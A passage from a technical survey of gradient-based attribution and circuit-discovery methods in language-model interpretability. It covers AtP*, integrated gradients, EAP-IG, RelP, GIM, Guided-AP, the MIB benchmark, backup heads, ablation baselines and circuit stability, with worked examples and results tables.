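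| Task | Error with plain ranking | Error with GradDrop ranking | Seconds per layer, plain | Seconds per layer, GradDrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 1.292% | 1.286% | 2.61 | 3.46 |
| Factual completion | 1.725% | 1.721% | 1.29 | 2.69 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.909% | 0.898% | 1.67 | 2.62 |

GradDrop took 33% to 109% longer for almost no improvement. However, most of the error in this measure comes from thousands of unpatched neurons, so recovering one badly ranked neuron would barely change it. In the main experiments on the same model, plain ranking already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, which left little for GradDrop to recover. The result is a good reason not to use GradDrop routinely on neurons, but it doesn't test the QK fix.

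Zhang and Wang make the more basic objection that both fixes are too local, because most of the error comes from curvature in later parts of the network. That description fits the QK fix, which corrects a single softmax and leaves the rest of the estimate linear, but not GradDrop, which changes the paths through later layers and doesn't try to correct curvature.

Zhang and Wang also tested their own implementation of AtP\* on Pythia-410M, since no official code was available. It reduced the error from 4.4% to 2.9% for attention heads and from 35.2% to 33.8% for neurons before the activation function. However, they describe the query-key fix as linearising the softmax, whereas the 2024 method recomputes it exactly. They describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas the original drops every layer in turn. They also measured the error for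 head outputs, whose estimates the original query-key fix doesn't change. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well the 2024 method works.

Kramár and colleagues left GradDrop out of the version they recommend for scoring connections. If two paths from a component cancel, the first connection on each path gets its own score, so the cancellation is visible without extra backward passes. Much of the later work on circuits also scores connections, but with a different correction. For example, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses EAP-IG, which it describes as state of the art and which averages gradients at several points between the two prompts. Averaging can also help with saturation, because some of these points may fall on the steep part of the sigmoid.

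## Do averaged gradients, altered gradients or a few exact measurements do better?

AtP\* fixes two failures of the gradient estimate, saturated attention and cancelling paths. Several other methods are meant to improve all the scores at once. Some average the gradient over points between the original activation and the baseline, and others change the rules of the backward pass. Another approach keeps the ordinary gradient but measures a few effects exactly, then uses the gradient estimate's errors on those effects to correct the remaining scores.

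### Averaging the gradient along a path

*Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017 for scoring a network's inputs, replaces the slope at the original activation $a$ with the average slope on the straight line from the baseline $a'$ to $a$:

$$s_{\text{IG}} = (a - a') \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla f\bigl(a' + t(a - a')\bigr)\,dt .$$

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, this equals the true difference $f(a) - f(a')$. If $a$ has several entries, their scores add up to that difference, a property called *completeness*. With $f(a) = 2a + 0.5a^2$, the slope rises linearly from 2 at $a = 0$ to 3 at $a = 1$. Its average is 2.5, so the score for an output of 1 is exactly the true effect of 2.5, while the plain gradient gives 3. The score is also exact for $\mathrm{ReLU}(a - 1)$, despite the corner at $a = 1$. Between 0 and 3, the slope is 0 for the first third and 1 for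 the rest, so the score is $3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 2$, the true difference.

Code can only average the gradient over a finite number of points $m$. Seth and colleagues give a formula that places them at fractions $1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$ of the way from the baseline to the input. In the quadratic example, the error is $0.5/m$, so one point gives the plain gradient's answer of 3 and five points give 2.6. In the earlier example of saturated attention, the weight falls by 0.724 when $z$ moves from 5 to −1. The plain gradient predicts a fall of 0.040, and averaging over five points predicts 0.598.

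Completeness guarantees the total, but it doesn't make each score equal to the effect of removing that component. Suppose that either of two heads can produce a logit difference of 3 on its own:

$$f(a_1, a_2) = 3\min(1,\, a_1 + a_2), \qquad a_1 = a_2 = 1 .$$

Removing either head alone doesn't change $f$, but removing both lowers it by 3. If we move both outputs from 0 to 1 together, the slope for each head is 3 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so each head scores 1.5. The scores add up to 3, the effect of removing both heads, but neither score matches the effect of removing one. To measure that effect with integrated gradients, we have to move one output and hold the other fixed.

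Moving one component at a time rarely makes sense, however, because it takes $m$ forward and $m$ backward passes per component, while patching gives the exact answer in one forward pass. On the IOI task in Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues integrated over a separate eight-point path for each of 256 neurons in a layer. This took 147 seconds per layer, while patching all 14,336 neurons took 125 seconds. Integrated gradients therefore saves time only if many components share one path.

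### Edge attribution patching and its integrated versions

Researchers mostly use shared paths to find *circuits*, the small sets of components and connections that carry out a task. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced a simple method that needs no path, called *edge attribution patching* (EAP). It scores every connection with the formula given earlier for CircuitKIT, then keeps the $k$ connections with the largest absolute scores. One backward pass is enough because all connections into a component share the gradient at its input. The search algorithm ACDC instead removes connections one by one and runs a forward pass for each candidate to check the metric.

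The KL divergence has zero gradient at the original activations, so EAP can't use it, and the 2023 paper uses task-specific metrics instead. Averaging the gradient along a path from the original activation to the baseline removes this restriction. For example, if the metric is $a^2$ and the original activation is 0, the gradient there is zero, but the average gradient between 0 and a baseline of 1 is 1, which gives the correct change of 1.

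EAP-IG is EAP with averaged gradients. Its most common version interpolates between the token embeddings of the two prompts:

```
for k = 1 to m:
    e = other_emb + (k / m) * (orig_emb - other_emb)
    grad += gradient(metric(run_from(e)), node_inputs) / m
for each connection u -> v:
    score[u, v] = dot(act[u] - other[u], grad[v])
```

Here `act` and `other` hold the activations on the original and contrasting prompts. With ten interpolation points, the gradients take about as much compute as 30 forward passes, regardless of how many components the model has. Another version interpolates internal activations instead of embeddings.

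When the path runs through the embeddings, completeness holds for the embeddings' scores but not for the scores of internal components. For example, let the embedding be a single number $x$ that moves from 0 to 1, let a component output $a = x^2$, and let the metric be $a^2$. Patching the component changes the metric by 1. The gradient with respect to $a$ is $2a = 2x^2$, which averages $\tfrac{2}{3}$ over the path, so the score is 0.67 even with infinitely many points. The score is too low because evenly spaced values of $x$ put too many values of $a$ near zero. In a real model, the other components also change along the path, so the average includes gradients from runs in which they no longer have their original values.

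*EAP-GP* (2025) argues that a straight path is chosen without regard to the model and can get stuck in saturated regions, where the gradients are close to zero. It therefore builds its path step by step. According to Seth and colleagues, each step uses the gradient at the current embedding to move in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output on the contrasting prompt. All steps have the same length, and the method takes roughly twice as long as EAP-IG with the same number of steps.

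But the near-zero gradients in a flat region are correct, because the output really doesn't change there. Integrated gradients gives the right total when it averages over the flat and steep parts in the correct proportions, and saturation only means that it needs more points. In the attention example, averaging over only the steep part between $z = 1$ and $z = -1$ would predict a fall of 1.39, nearly twice the true 0.724. On a curved path, multiplying each gradient by the step taken there preserves completeness. EAP-GP instead multiplies the whole activation difference by the average gradient, as EAP-IG does, so an adapted path may improve the choice of connections without giving accurate effect sizes.

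### Changing the backward pass

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the formula for attribution patching but replace the gradient with a coefficient from *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP). LRP passes a network's output backwards from layer to layer and divides it among the inputs of each layer so that the total stays the same. The researchers argue that plain gradients are too noisy in deep networks and that several transformer operations break this conservation. GIM, from Edin and colleagues, also changes the backward pass, but its aim is to account for interactions between components. The two methods use these rules:

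| Operation | RelP | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm or RMSNorm | Treat the scale as a constant | Treat the scale as a constant |
| MLP activation function | Use output divided by input instead of the slope | Ordinary gradient |
| Linear map | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient |
| Attention softmax | Ordinary gradient | Gradient of a flatter softmax |
| Queries times keys, and attention weights times values | Ordinary gradient | Half the gradient |
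| Gate in a gated MLP | Half the gradient | Half the gradient |

Each method still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, and most of the rules take a line or two of code. LRP also has an attention rule that treats the attention weights as constants, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't use it in their experiments. Edin and colleagues object that this rule discards any effect a component has by changing where a head attends.

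The rule for activation functions replaces the tangent with a straight line through the origin. GPT-2 uses the GELU function, $x\,\Phi(x)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. At $x = -1$ the output is −0.159. The slope is −0.083, while the output divided by the input is 0.159. The two coefficients even have opposite signs, and which one is better depends on the size of the change:

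| Change in the neuron's input | True change in output | Plain gradient | RelP's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.9 | −0.007 | −0.008 | +0.016 |
| −1 to 0 | +0.159 | −0.083 | +0.159 |
| −1 to 1 | +1.000 | −0.167 | +0.317 |

RelP's rule gives the exact effect of setting the input to zero, but the wrong sign for the effect of a very small change. It is therefore a guess about the effect of a large change rather than a more accurate derivative.

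Halving the gradient corrects a form of double counting. If both factors in a product are proportional to the same input, multiplying the input by its gradient gives twice the true effect of removing it. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input of 3 becomes a query of 12 and a key of 15. Their product is 180, so removing the input has an effect of 180, but the gradient estimate is 360 and must be halved. If a component affects only the query, however, the original estimate is already correct at 180, and halving it gives 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that dividing by two is too coarse because a single component may contribute more to one factor than to the other.

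### How well RelP matches patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of IOI prompts with the two names swapped. The table gives the correlation between estimated and measured changes in the logit difference, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship:

| Model | Residual stream, gradient | Residual stream, RelP | Attention outputs, gradient | Attention outputs, RelP | MLP outputs, gradient | MLP outputs, RelP |
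|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
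| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream, where plain attribution patching is weakest, and mostly small for attention outputs. RelP did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, which matters because fast estimates are most useful for large models.

A high correlation, like a correct ranking, doesn't guarantee accurate effect sizes. A few extreme values can also dominate it, so much of the improvement for MLPs may come from the first MLP, where plain gradients give poor estimates. For GPT-2, the only changes to the ordinary gradient were the frozen LayerNorm scales and the rule for activation functions. Baroni and colleagues found no clear improvement in gradient estimates for the residual stream after removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small, which suggests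 that the activation rule may matter more. But the two studies used different error measures, and neither tested the rules separately.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits of SAE latents in Pythia-70M. The task was to choose a verb form that agrees with its subject, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". They measured a circuit's *faithfulness*, which is the share of the full model's performance that remains when only the circuit $C$ is active:

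$$F(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $m(N)$ is the metric for the full network and $m(\varnothing)$ is the metric with every component ablated. On 100 held-out examples, RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from ten-step integrated gradients, and somewhat more faithful for circuits made of neurons. About 100 latents accounted for most of the model's performance, while around 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. The evaluation left out the first third of the network, where components often respond to specific words that may not appear in the held-out examples.

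### When two tokens carry the same information

GIM's new rule concerns attention. Suppose that a head attends equally to two tokens with the same value vector. If we lower the attention score of one token, the softmax shifts the weight to the other, so the head's output hardly changes. Edin and colleagues call this *attention self-repair*. With attention weights $p_j$ and gradients $g_j$ with respect to those weights, the gradient for the score $s_j$ is

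$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial s_j} = p_j \sum_{k \neq j} p_k (g_j - g_k) .$$

If all the tokens that get substantial attention have the same $g$, their terms cancel and only the tokens with tiny weights contribute. The gradient is then close to zero even though the information matters.

During the backward pass, GIM divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 before recomputing the softmax. This makes the weights more even and gives the other tokens more influence on the gradient. Suppose three tokens have attention scores of 5, 5 and 0, and values of 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.997. If we use the flatter weights in the formula above, the estimates for setting scores to zero are:

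| Scores set to zero | True drop in output | Plain gradient | Flatter softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two large scores | 0.003 | 0.008 | 0.095 |
| Both | 0.330 | 0.017 | 0.189 |

The flatter softmax estimates the joint effect much better and the individual effect much worse. Edin and colleagues chose it to estimate joint effects, and they say the right choice depends on the causal question. When they ablated the two largest attention scores together in Llama-3.2-1B, the flatter softmax estimated the effect more accurately than ordinary gradients did. By their criterion, self-repair occurred in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input depending on the model and dataset.

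The new rule that flattens the softmax seems to contribute less to GIM's performance than the other two changes. To save compute, Edin and colleagues tested the changes separately on input tokens instead of internal components. They removed the highest-scoring tokens and measured how much the model's output fell, so a larger drop means better attribution scores. On yes-or-no questions with Gemma-2-2B, the drop was 0.59 with the full method, 0.53 without the softmax rule, 0.37 without frozen LayerNorm scales, and 0.09 without the halved gradients. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the softmax rule made no difference. These results may not carry over exactly to circuits.

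### Correcting the rest from a few measurements

Zhang and colleagues' method, Guided-AP, measures a few effects exactly and uses the recurring errors described earlier to correct the other estimates, without changing the gradient.

On a single prompt, where many errors have the same sign, Guided-AP sorts a layer's neurons by the size of their estimated effects, divides them into eight equal groups, and patches 64 neurons spread evenly across the groups. It then takes the median difference between the exact effects and the estimates, and adds it to the estimate for every neuron it doesn't patch. It uses the remaining 192 of its 256 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimated effects. The median prevents one unusual neuron from distorting the correction. For example, if five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50, the median is 0.03 but the mean is 0.124.

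The main comparison is with a method that spends the same time patching only the neurons with the largest estimates. Guided-AP's average error on Gemma-2-9B was 17% lower on IOI, 26% lower on factual completion and 20% lower on subject–verb agreement. For Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, the reductions ranged from 11% to 24%. The next table comes from a smaller set of 30 prompt groups for each task on Gemma-2-9B, and gives the total absolute error as a percentage of the total absolute effect:

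| Method | IOI | Factual completion | Subject–verb agreement | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 1.474% | 1.828% | 1.404% | 0.28–0.29 |
| Patch the largest estimates | 1.292% | 1.725% | 0.909% | 1.29–2.61 |
| Guided-AP | 0.952% | 1.230% | 0.723% | 1.30–2.69 |
| Patch every neuron | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53–125 |

The gradient estimates were already good here, so a 26% reduction amounts to only about half a percentage point. Guided-AP helps measure many small effects accurately, but on these tasks it adds little to finding the most important neurons, because the simpler method already finds nearly all of them.

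Whether Guided-AP saves time depends on the accuracy required. Patching the largest estimates took 2,416 measurements and 16.4 seconds per layer to bring the average error on IOI below 1%, while Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds. On subject–verb agreement, 32 ordinary measurements reached the same target in 0.4 seconds. Guided-AP missed the target on factual completion, with an error of 1.2%.

The correction also needs a representative sample. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the median from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error increased in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled on IOI in Gemma-2-9B. The errors' tendency to share a sign also isn't always strong. On Gemma-2-9B, at least three quarters of the errors shared a sign in only about half of the cases.

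Some of the shared error may come from rounding. Every effect is measured by subtracting the same unpatched logit difference, so a rounding error in that number shifts all the effects equally. When Zhang and colleagues recalculated the reference effects with a higher-precision readout, Guided-AP's advantage on Gemma-2-9B fell from 17–26% to 10–23%. This suggests rounding accounts for part of the improvement, but not most of it.

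### Correcting averages over many prompts

A component's estimates tend to have similar errors on different prompts of the same task, and Guided-AP uses this to correct averages over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 groups of calibration prompts, computed each measured head's average error, and added it to that head's average estimate on 100 new groups. On factual completion, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% without any patching on the new prompts. The measurements covered only 13% to 18% of the heads, and the other heads kept their original estimates.

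Averaging the 1,600 measured effects, without using the gradient estimates for the new prompts, gave 6 to 15 times as much error. A likely reason is that each head's effect varies more between prompts than its estimation error does.

The same correction increased the error on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 52%. Zhang and colleagues think selection bias is responsible, because they measured heads on prompts where the estimates were large. Suppose a head's error is 0.5 on one prompt in five and zero on the rest, so its average error is 0.1. If the calibration measures the head only on the prompts with the error, it adds 0.5 to the average estimate and turns an error of 0.1 into one of 0.4 in the opposite direction. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the average error and is less than twice as large.

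On subject–verb agreement, the correction had no clear benefit for average effects, and it didn't clearly help find the ten most important heads on any task. Where it did help, Zhang and colleagues estimate that an analysis would need about 500 to 2,700 prompts for the benefit to make up for the calibration time. With only 100 prompts, it was better to use that time to patch the heads with the largest estimates.

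### Results on a shared benchmark

These methods are hard to compare because each comes with its own tests. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to provide common tasks and metrics. One of its two tracks tests how well methods find circuits for IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that train a mask to select which parts of the model to keep did best on that track.

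For each method, the benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and replaces everything outside the circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt. It then measures faithfulness with the formula above. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. Edin and colleagues report these values on the public test set:

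| Method | Average over 11 model-task combinations | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| EAP | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG, path through activations | 1.30 | 1.82 | 1.63 | 0.77 |
| EAP-IG, path through inputs | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
| Exact patching of each connection | – | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| EAP-IG combined with a trained mask | – | 2.23 | 1.88 | 1.22 |
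| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

Averaging gradients clearly improved on plain EAP, especially when the average was taken along a path through the inputs. GIM needs just one backward pass and did better than both versions of EAP-IG on all 11 combinations. EAP-IG with a trained mask also beat either version of EAP-IG alone in the three cases where Edin and colleagues list a result. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, also found it particularly effective to combine several methods, as well as to filter out components whose contributions are unstable.

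But a circuit can have a high CPR without behaving like the full model. A perfect copy has a faithfulness of 1. GIM's average of 2.13 means its circuits often had a much larger logit difference than the model itself, because they left out connections that work against the right answer. The benchmark's second metric, the *circuit-model distance* (CMD), measures the area between the faithfulness curve and 1, so it also penalises circuits whose faithfulness is above 1. A circuit with a faithfulness of 2 at every size has a CPR of 2 and a CMD of 1, while a perfect copy has a CPR of 1 and a CMD of 0. GIM's CMD was only comparable to EAP-IG's. Edin and colleagues point out that CMD ranks connections by their absolute scores, so it doesn't reward methods for getting the sign right and penalises those that detect harmful connections.

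Both metrics also give most of the weight to very large circuits. Circuits with 20% to 100% of the connections make up 80% of the area, while those with less than 1% make up 1%. Researchers who want a circuit small enough to study by hand should look at the faithfulness of small circuits separately.

### Why faithful circuits can come from inaccurate scores

Surprisingly, exact patching of each connection did not always produce the best circuits in the table. On both Qwen-2.5 tasks, it had a lower CPR than GIM and EAP-IG with a path through the inputs, even though those methods only approximate the effects that patching measures exactly.

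This happens because patching changes one connection at a time, while the circuit test removes a large part of the model at once. In the earlier example of two interchangeable heads, removing either one has no effect, so exact patching gives both a score of zero. The plain gradient is also zero. A circuit built from these scores could leave out both heads, and the logit difference would fall from 3 to 0. Integrated gradients along a shared path gives each head a score of 1.5, which overestimates the effect of removing that head alone but keeps both heads in the circuit. GIM's flatter softmax does something similar for attention scores that can replace one another.

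This also helps to explain why GIM did badly in Zhang and Wang's tests of individual components, where its errors on the five largest effects were larger than the plain gradient's in 12 of 13 comparisons. Those tests measured how well a method estimates the effect of patching one component, and GIM is designed to estimate something else. The tests also depend on the scale of the scores, while a circuit depends only on their order. Zhang and colleagues note that Guided-AP's low error for individual effects doesn't imply that the highest-scoring components form a faithful circuit.

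Methods meant to approximate patching can also disagree with each other. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) applied EAP-IG and RelP to six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The two methods' rankings of attention heads and MLPs on the same example had an average correlation of 0.36. When Li and Subramani built circuits from the components that often ranked in the top 10%, the two methods' circuits for the same task had 23% of their combined components in common. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had 56% in common, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. In the two Gemma models, over 93% of the components in EAP-IG's circuits were MLPs.

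The low correlation means EAP-IG and RelP can't both estimate individual effects accurately on these tasks. RelP correlates highly with patching on IOI, but those results cover a single task and mostly smaller models, so they don't show which method is better. Patching a random sample of components, as Guided-AP does, would show directly which method's estimates are closer to the patching results for a given model and task. Choosing between the methods for building a circuit would instead require comparing the circuits they produce, by ablating everything outside each one.

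## What does a high score not show?

A perfect gradient estimate would equal the effect of patching one component, on one set of prompts, with one baseline. That effect can still mislead us about what the component does. In the best-known example, other heads compensate when we remove one.

### Backup heads

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation to knock out all three of GPT-2 small's name mover heads at once, and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. They searched again for heads with a direct effect on the logits and found that other heads had taken over. They named the eight with the largest effects *backup name movers*.

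Before the knockout, four of these eight heads behaved much like name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied them, one mostly copied the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Wang and colleagues suspected the compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network, but they didn't test this.

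Suppose a name mover head adds 3 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds nothing unless the name mover is removed, in which case it adds 2.8. Removing the name mover then lowers the logit difference by only 0.2. This is the correct effect of removing it, but greatly understates the 3 it contributes in the ordinary run. Removing the backup alone has no effect, but removing both heads lowers the logit difference by 3. Direct logit attribution would assign 3 to the name mover, but would still assign zero to the backup.

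### Two components joined by AND or OR

Consider two components that both output 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the contrasting one. In an AND circuit, the metric is 3 only if both outputs are 1, so $m = 3ab$. In an OR circuit, one output is enough, so $m = 3(a + b - ab)$. We can remove a component by patching the contrasting output into the original run, or restore it by patching the original output into the contrasting run:

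| Circuit | Remove one | Remove both | Restore one | Restore both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −3 | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| OR | 0 | −3 | +3 | +3 |

Both formulas are linear in each component's output when the other is held fixed, so the gradient gives every single-component effect in the table exactly. But the effects of removing each component alone add up to −6 in the AND circuit and 0 in the OR circuit, while removing both together changes the metric by −3 in either circuit.

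Scoring in both directions takes one more backward pass, on the contrasting prompt, and helps tell the two cases apart. If a component matters when we remove it but not when we restore it, it probably works only together with another component. The opposite pattern suggests that another component can do the same job. However, a backup head that writes nothing in the original run scores zero in both directions, because the output we would restore is zero. To find it, we have to remove the name mover first.

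Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect with MLPs. GPT-2 small could still do the IOI task when they knocked out any one MLP except the first, but it failed when they knocked out the other eleven together. Someone who tested the MLPs only one at a time might conclude that none of the eleven matters.

### Testing sets of components together

A circuit can reproduce a model's behaviour and still leave out important components. In the OR circuit, a subcircuit with only $a$ gives the right answer, so it is faithful, but it leaves out $b$, which the model also uses.

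Wang and colleagues therefore ask a circuit to match the model under further damage as well. If $F(C)$ is the average logit difference with everything outside circuit $C$ knocked out, and $M$ is the full model, then

$$\bigl|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\bigr|$$

should be small for every set $K$ of components in the circuit. They call this *completeness*. In the OR example, removing $a$ from both leaves the circuit with 0 and the model with 3, so the missing component shows up as a gap of 3.

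The full model's logit difference is 3.56, and the 26-head IOI circuit's is 0.46 lower. A smaller circuit without the backup or negative name movers differs from the model by only 0.1, so it looks better on faithfulness alone. But when researchers removed random sets of heads, or whole classes such as the name movers, from both the model and the smaller circuit, the model did much better.

The 26-head circuit passed both of these tests. But 26 heads can form about 67 million sets, so Wang and colleagues also built sets one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. Joint removal can therefore show that a circuit is missing something, but a circuit that passes may still fail on sets nobody tested.

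### What should we compare a component with?

The plain input-times-gradient score compares a component's output with zero, which may be far from anything the component ever produces. Suppose a head's output has two entries. The first is always 5, and the second is 2 when the answer is "Mary" and −2 when it is "John". Let the gradient of the logit difference be $(0.4, 0.5)$ and assume that the metric is linear, so that every score is exact. On a "Mary" prompt, the drop in the metric is:

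- 3 with a baseline of zero, because $5 \times 0.4 + 2 \times 0.5 = 3$
- 1 with the mean output $(5, 0)$ as the baseline
- 2 with the output on the "John" prompt, $(5, -2)$, as the baseline.

All three scores are correct, but they measure different things. Two thirds of the first score comes from an entry that never changes and so carries no information about which name is right. The second score measures what the head adds compared with an average prompt, and the third measures what it contributes to choosing "Mary" rather than "John".

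A mean also depends on which prompts we average over. If Wang and colleagues had averaged over IOI sentences instead of sentences with three different names, a duplicate-token head could have looked unimportant, because the average would still signal a repeated name.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways an ablation can harm a model. *Deletion* removes information about the prompt that later components need. *Spoofing* adds false information, which can make the model treat the prompt as a different one or put later layers into a state that never occurred in training. To measure how much the model relies on a component's information, we should count only the harm from deletion.

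To reduce spoofing, they replace the output with the constant that does the least damage over a whole set of prompts:

$$a^* = \arg\min_{v}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[L\bigl(M(x \mid a_c \leftarrow v),\, M(x)\bigr)\Bigr] ,$$

where $L$ measures the loss relative to the unablated model's own predictions. They call this *optimal ablation*. To find $a^*$, they start from the mean output and improve it by gradient descent. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower expected loss. A random replacement, for example, has the average loss of many constants, and none of those constants is better than the best one.

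Li and Janson compared six kinds of ablation on the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. For the median component, the third column below gives the loss caused by optimal ablation divided by the loss caused by each method. The last column shows how each method's ranking of components compares with the ranking from counterfactual ablation.

| Ablation | Replacement for the output | Optimal loss as a share of this loss | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
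|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | Average over IOI prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | Value on another IOI prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual mean | Average over prompts with unrelated names | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | Value on the same sentence with unrelated names | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | The best constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, replacing the output with a better constant than zero would have avoided almost 90% of the damage done by zeroing. Li and Janson attribute this excess damage entirely to spoofing, since neither constant contains any information about the individual prompt. Even an exact version of plain input-times-gradient scores would rank components by the effect of zeroing, so the low rank correlation for zero ablation is a reason for caution about those scores.

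Optimal ablation always has the lowest loss among the methods that ignore the prompt, so its low loss doesn't show that it measures importance correctly. The best constant can also carry information about the task. If the right answer were "Mary" on every prompt, the best constant for a name mover head would write "Mary", and the head would look useless. Varying the names across prompts prevents this.

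It also takes an optimisation for each component, so it loses most of the gradient method's speed. Using several contrasting prompts needs much less compute, since each new contrast takes only one more forward pass if we patch into the original run. If a head scores high with all of them, its score doesn't depend on one choice of contrast. If it scores high with only some, the differences between the contrasts can help identify what information it carries. In either case, the head could score differently with contrasts we haven't tried.

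### Do the same components come up again?

Researchers usually find a circuit by averaging each component's scores over one dataset and keeping the components with the highest averages. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested how much the circuit depends on the data and the settings.

Méloux and colleagues first measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. This variation is real, because exact patching has no approximation error. For the estimates from plain edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Méloux and colleagues describe the difference as noise from the approximation, but the EAP scores generally had a smaller standard deviation than the exact effects. The ratio of standard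 deviation to mean was higher for EAP because its means were smaller by an even larger factor.

An average score can still be useful when scores vary widely between prompts. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. Choosing a circuit is harder than estimating an average because a small change can add or remove connections close to the cutoff.

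To measure this, the researchers built circuits with EAP-IG, the version that averages gradients, for GPT-2 small and two 1-billion-parameter Llama models on three tasks. They compared circuits by the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. In one experiment, they drew 100 new datasets from the original by sampling with replacement (the bootstrap). The average index was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. The average was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts.

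Resampling one dataset changed the circuits more than generating a new one, which is odd because a new dataset also brings sampling noise. For the base Llama model on IOI, the circuits gave a different answer from the model on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap experiment but on only 15% with new datasets. The two experiments may therefore have differed in more than the resampling. Individual results also varied widely around the averages. Under the bootstrap, the index was 1.00 for GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement and 0.33 for the instruction-tuned Llama on Greater-Than.

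Changing the method had a larger effect in some cases. For the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits from seven settings, including plain EAP, with the most typical of those circuits. Plain EAP had an index of 0.417 on Greater-Than, 0.286 on IOI and 0.536 on subject–verb agreement. A variant that averages the gradients at the two endpoints had an index of 0.071 on IOI. But these circuits were tiny. The typical IOI circuit had six connections and plain EAP's had three, two of which matched. The circuits also disagreed with the model on around 70% or more of the IOI prompts, so the experiment compared circuits that didn't work well in the first place.

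The results were more reassuring for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than, where the researchers varied many settings together and produced 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of them, and the most common one, from the MLP in layer 10 to the logits, appeared in 91.5% of the circuits. There may therefore be a stable core of connections, while others vary with the settings.

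Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 bootstrap samples and tentatively suggest an average index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. They also recommend varying the contrast. When they made contrasting inputs by adding random noise to the embeddings, the circuit changed with the amount of noise. Passing these tests would show that a circuit is repeatable, but an estimate with the same error every time would also pass.

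### Is a component specific to the task?

A component can have a large effect on IOI because the model needs it for almost everything. To test for this, Li and Subramani removed each task's circuit and measured how much performance fell on each of their six tasks. They used EAP-IG and RelP rather than plain input-times-gradient scores.

For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected in at least half of its examples. They measured consistency as the average share of an example's selected components that belong to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they set the circuit's components to zero and measured accuracy on 200 other examples. The *specificity gap* is the drop in accuracy from removing a task's own circuit minus the average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits.

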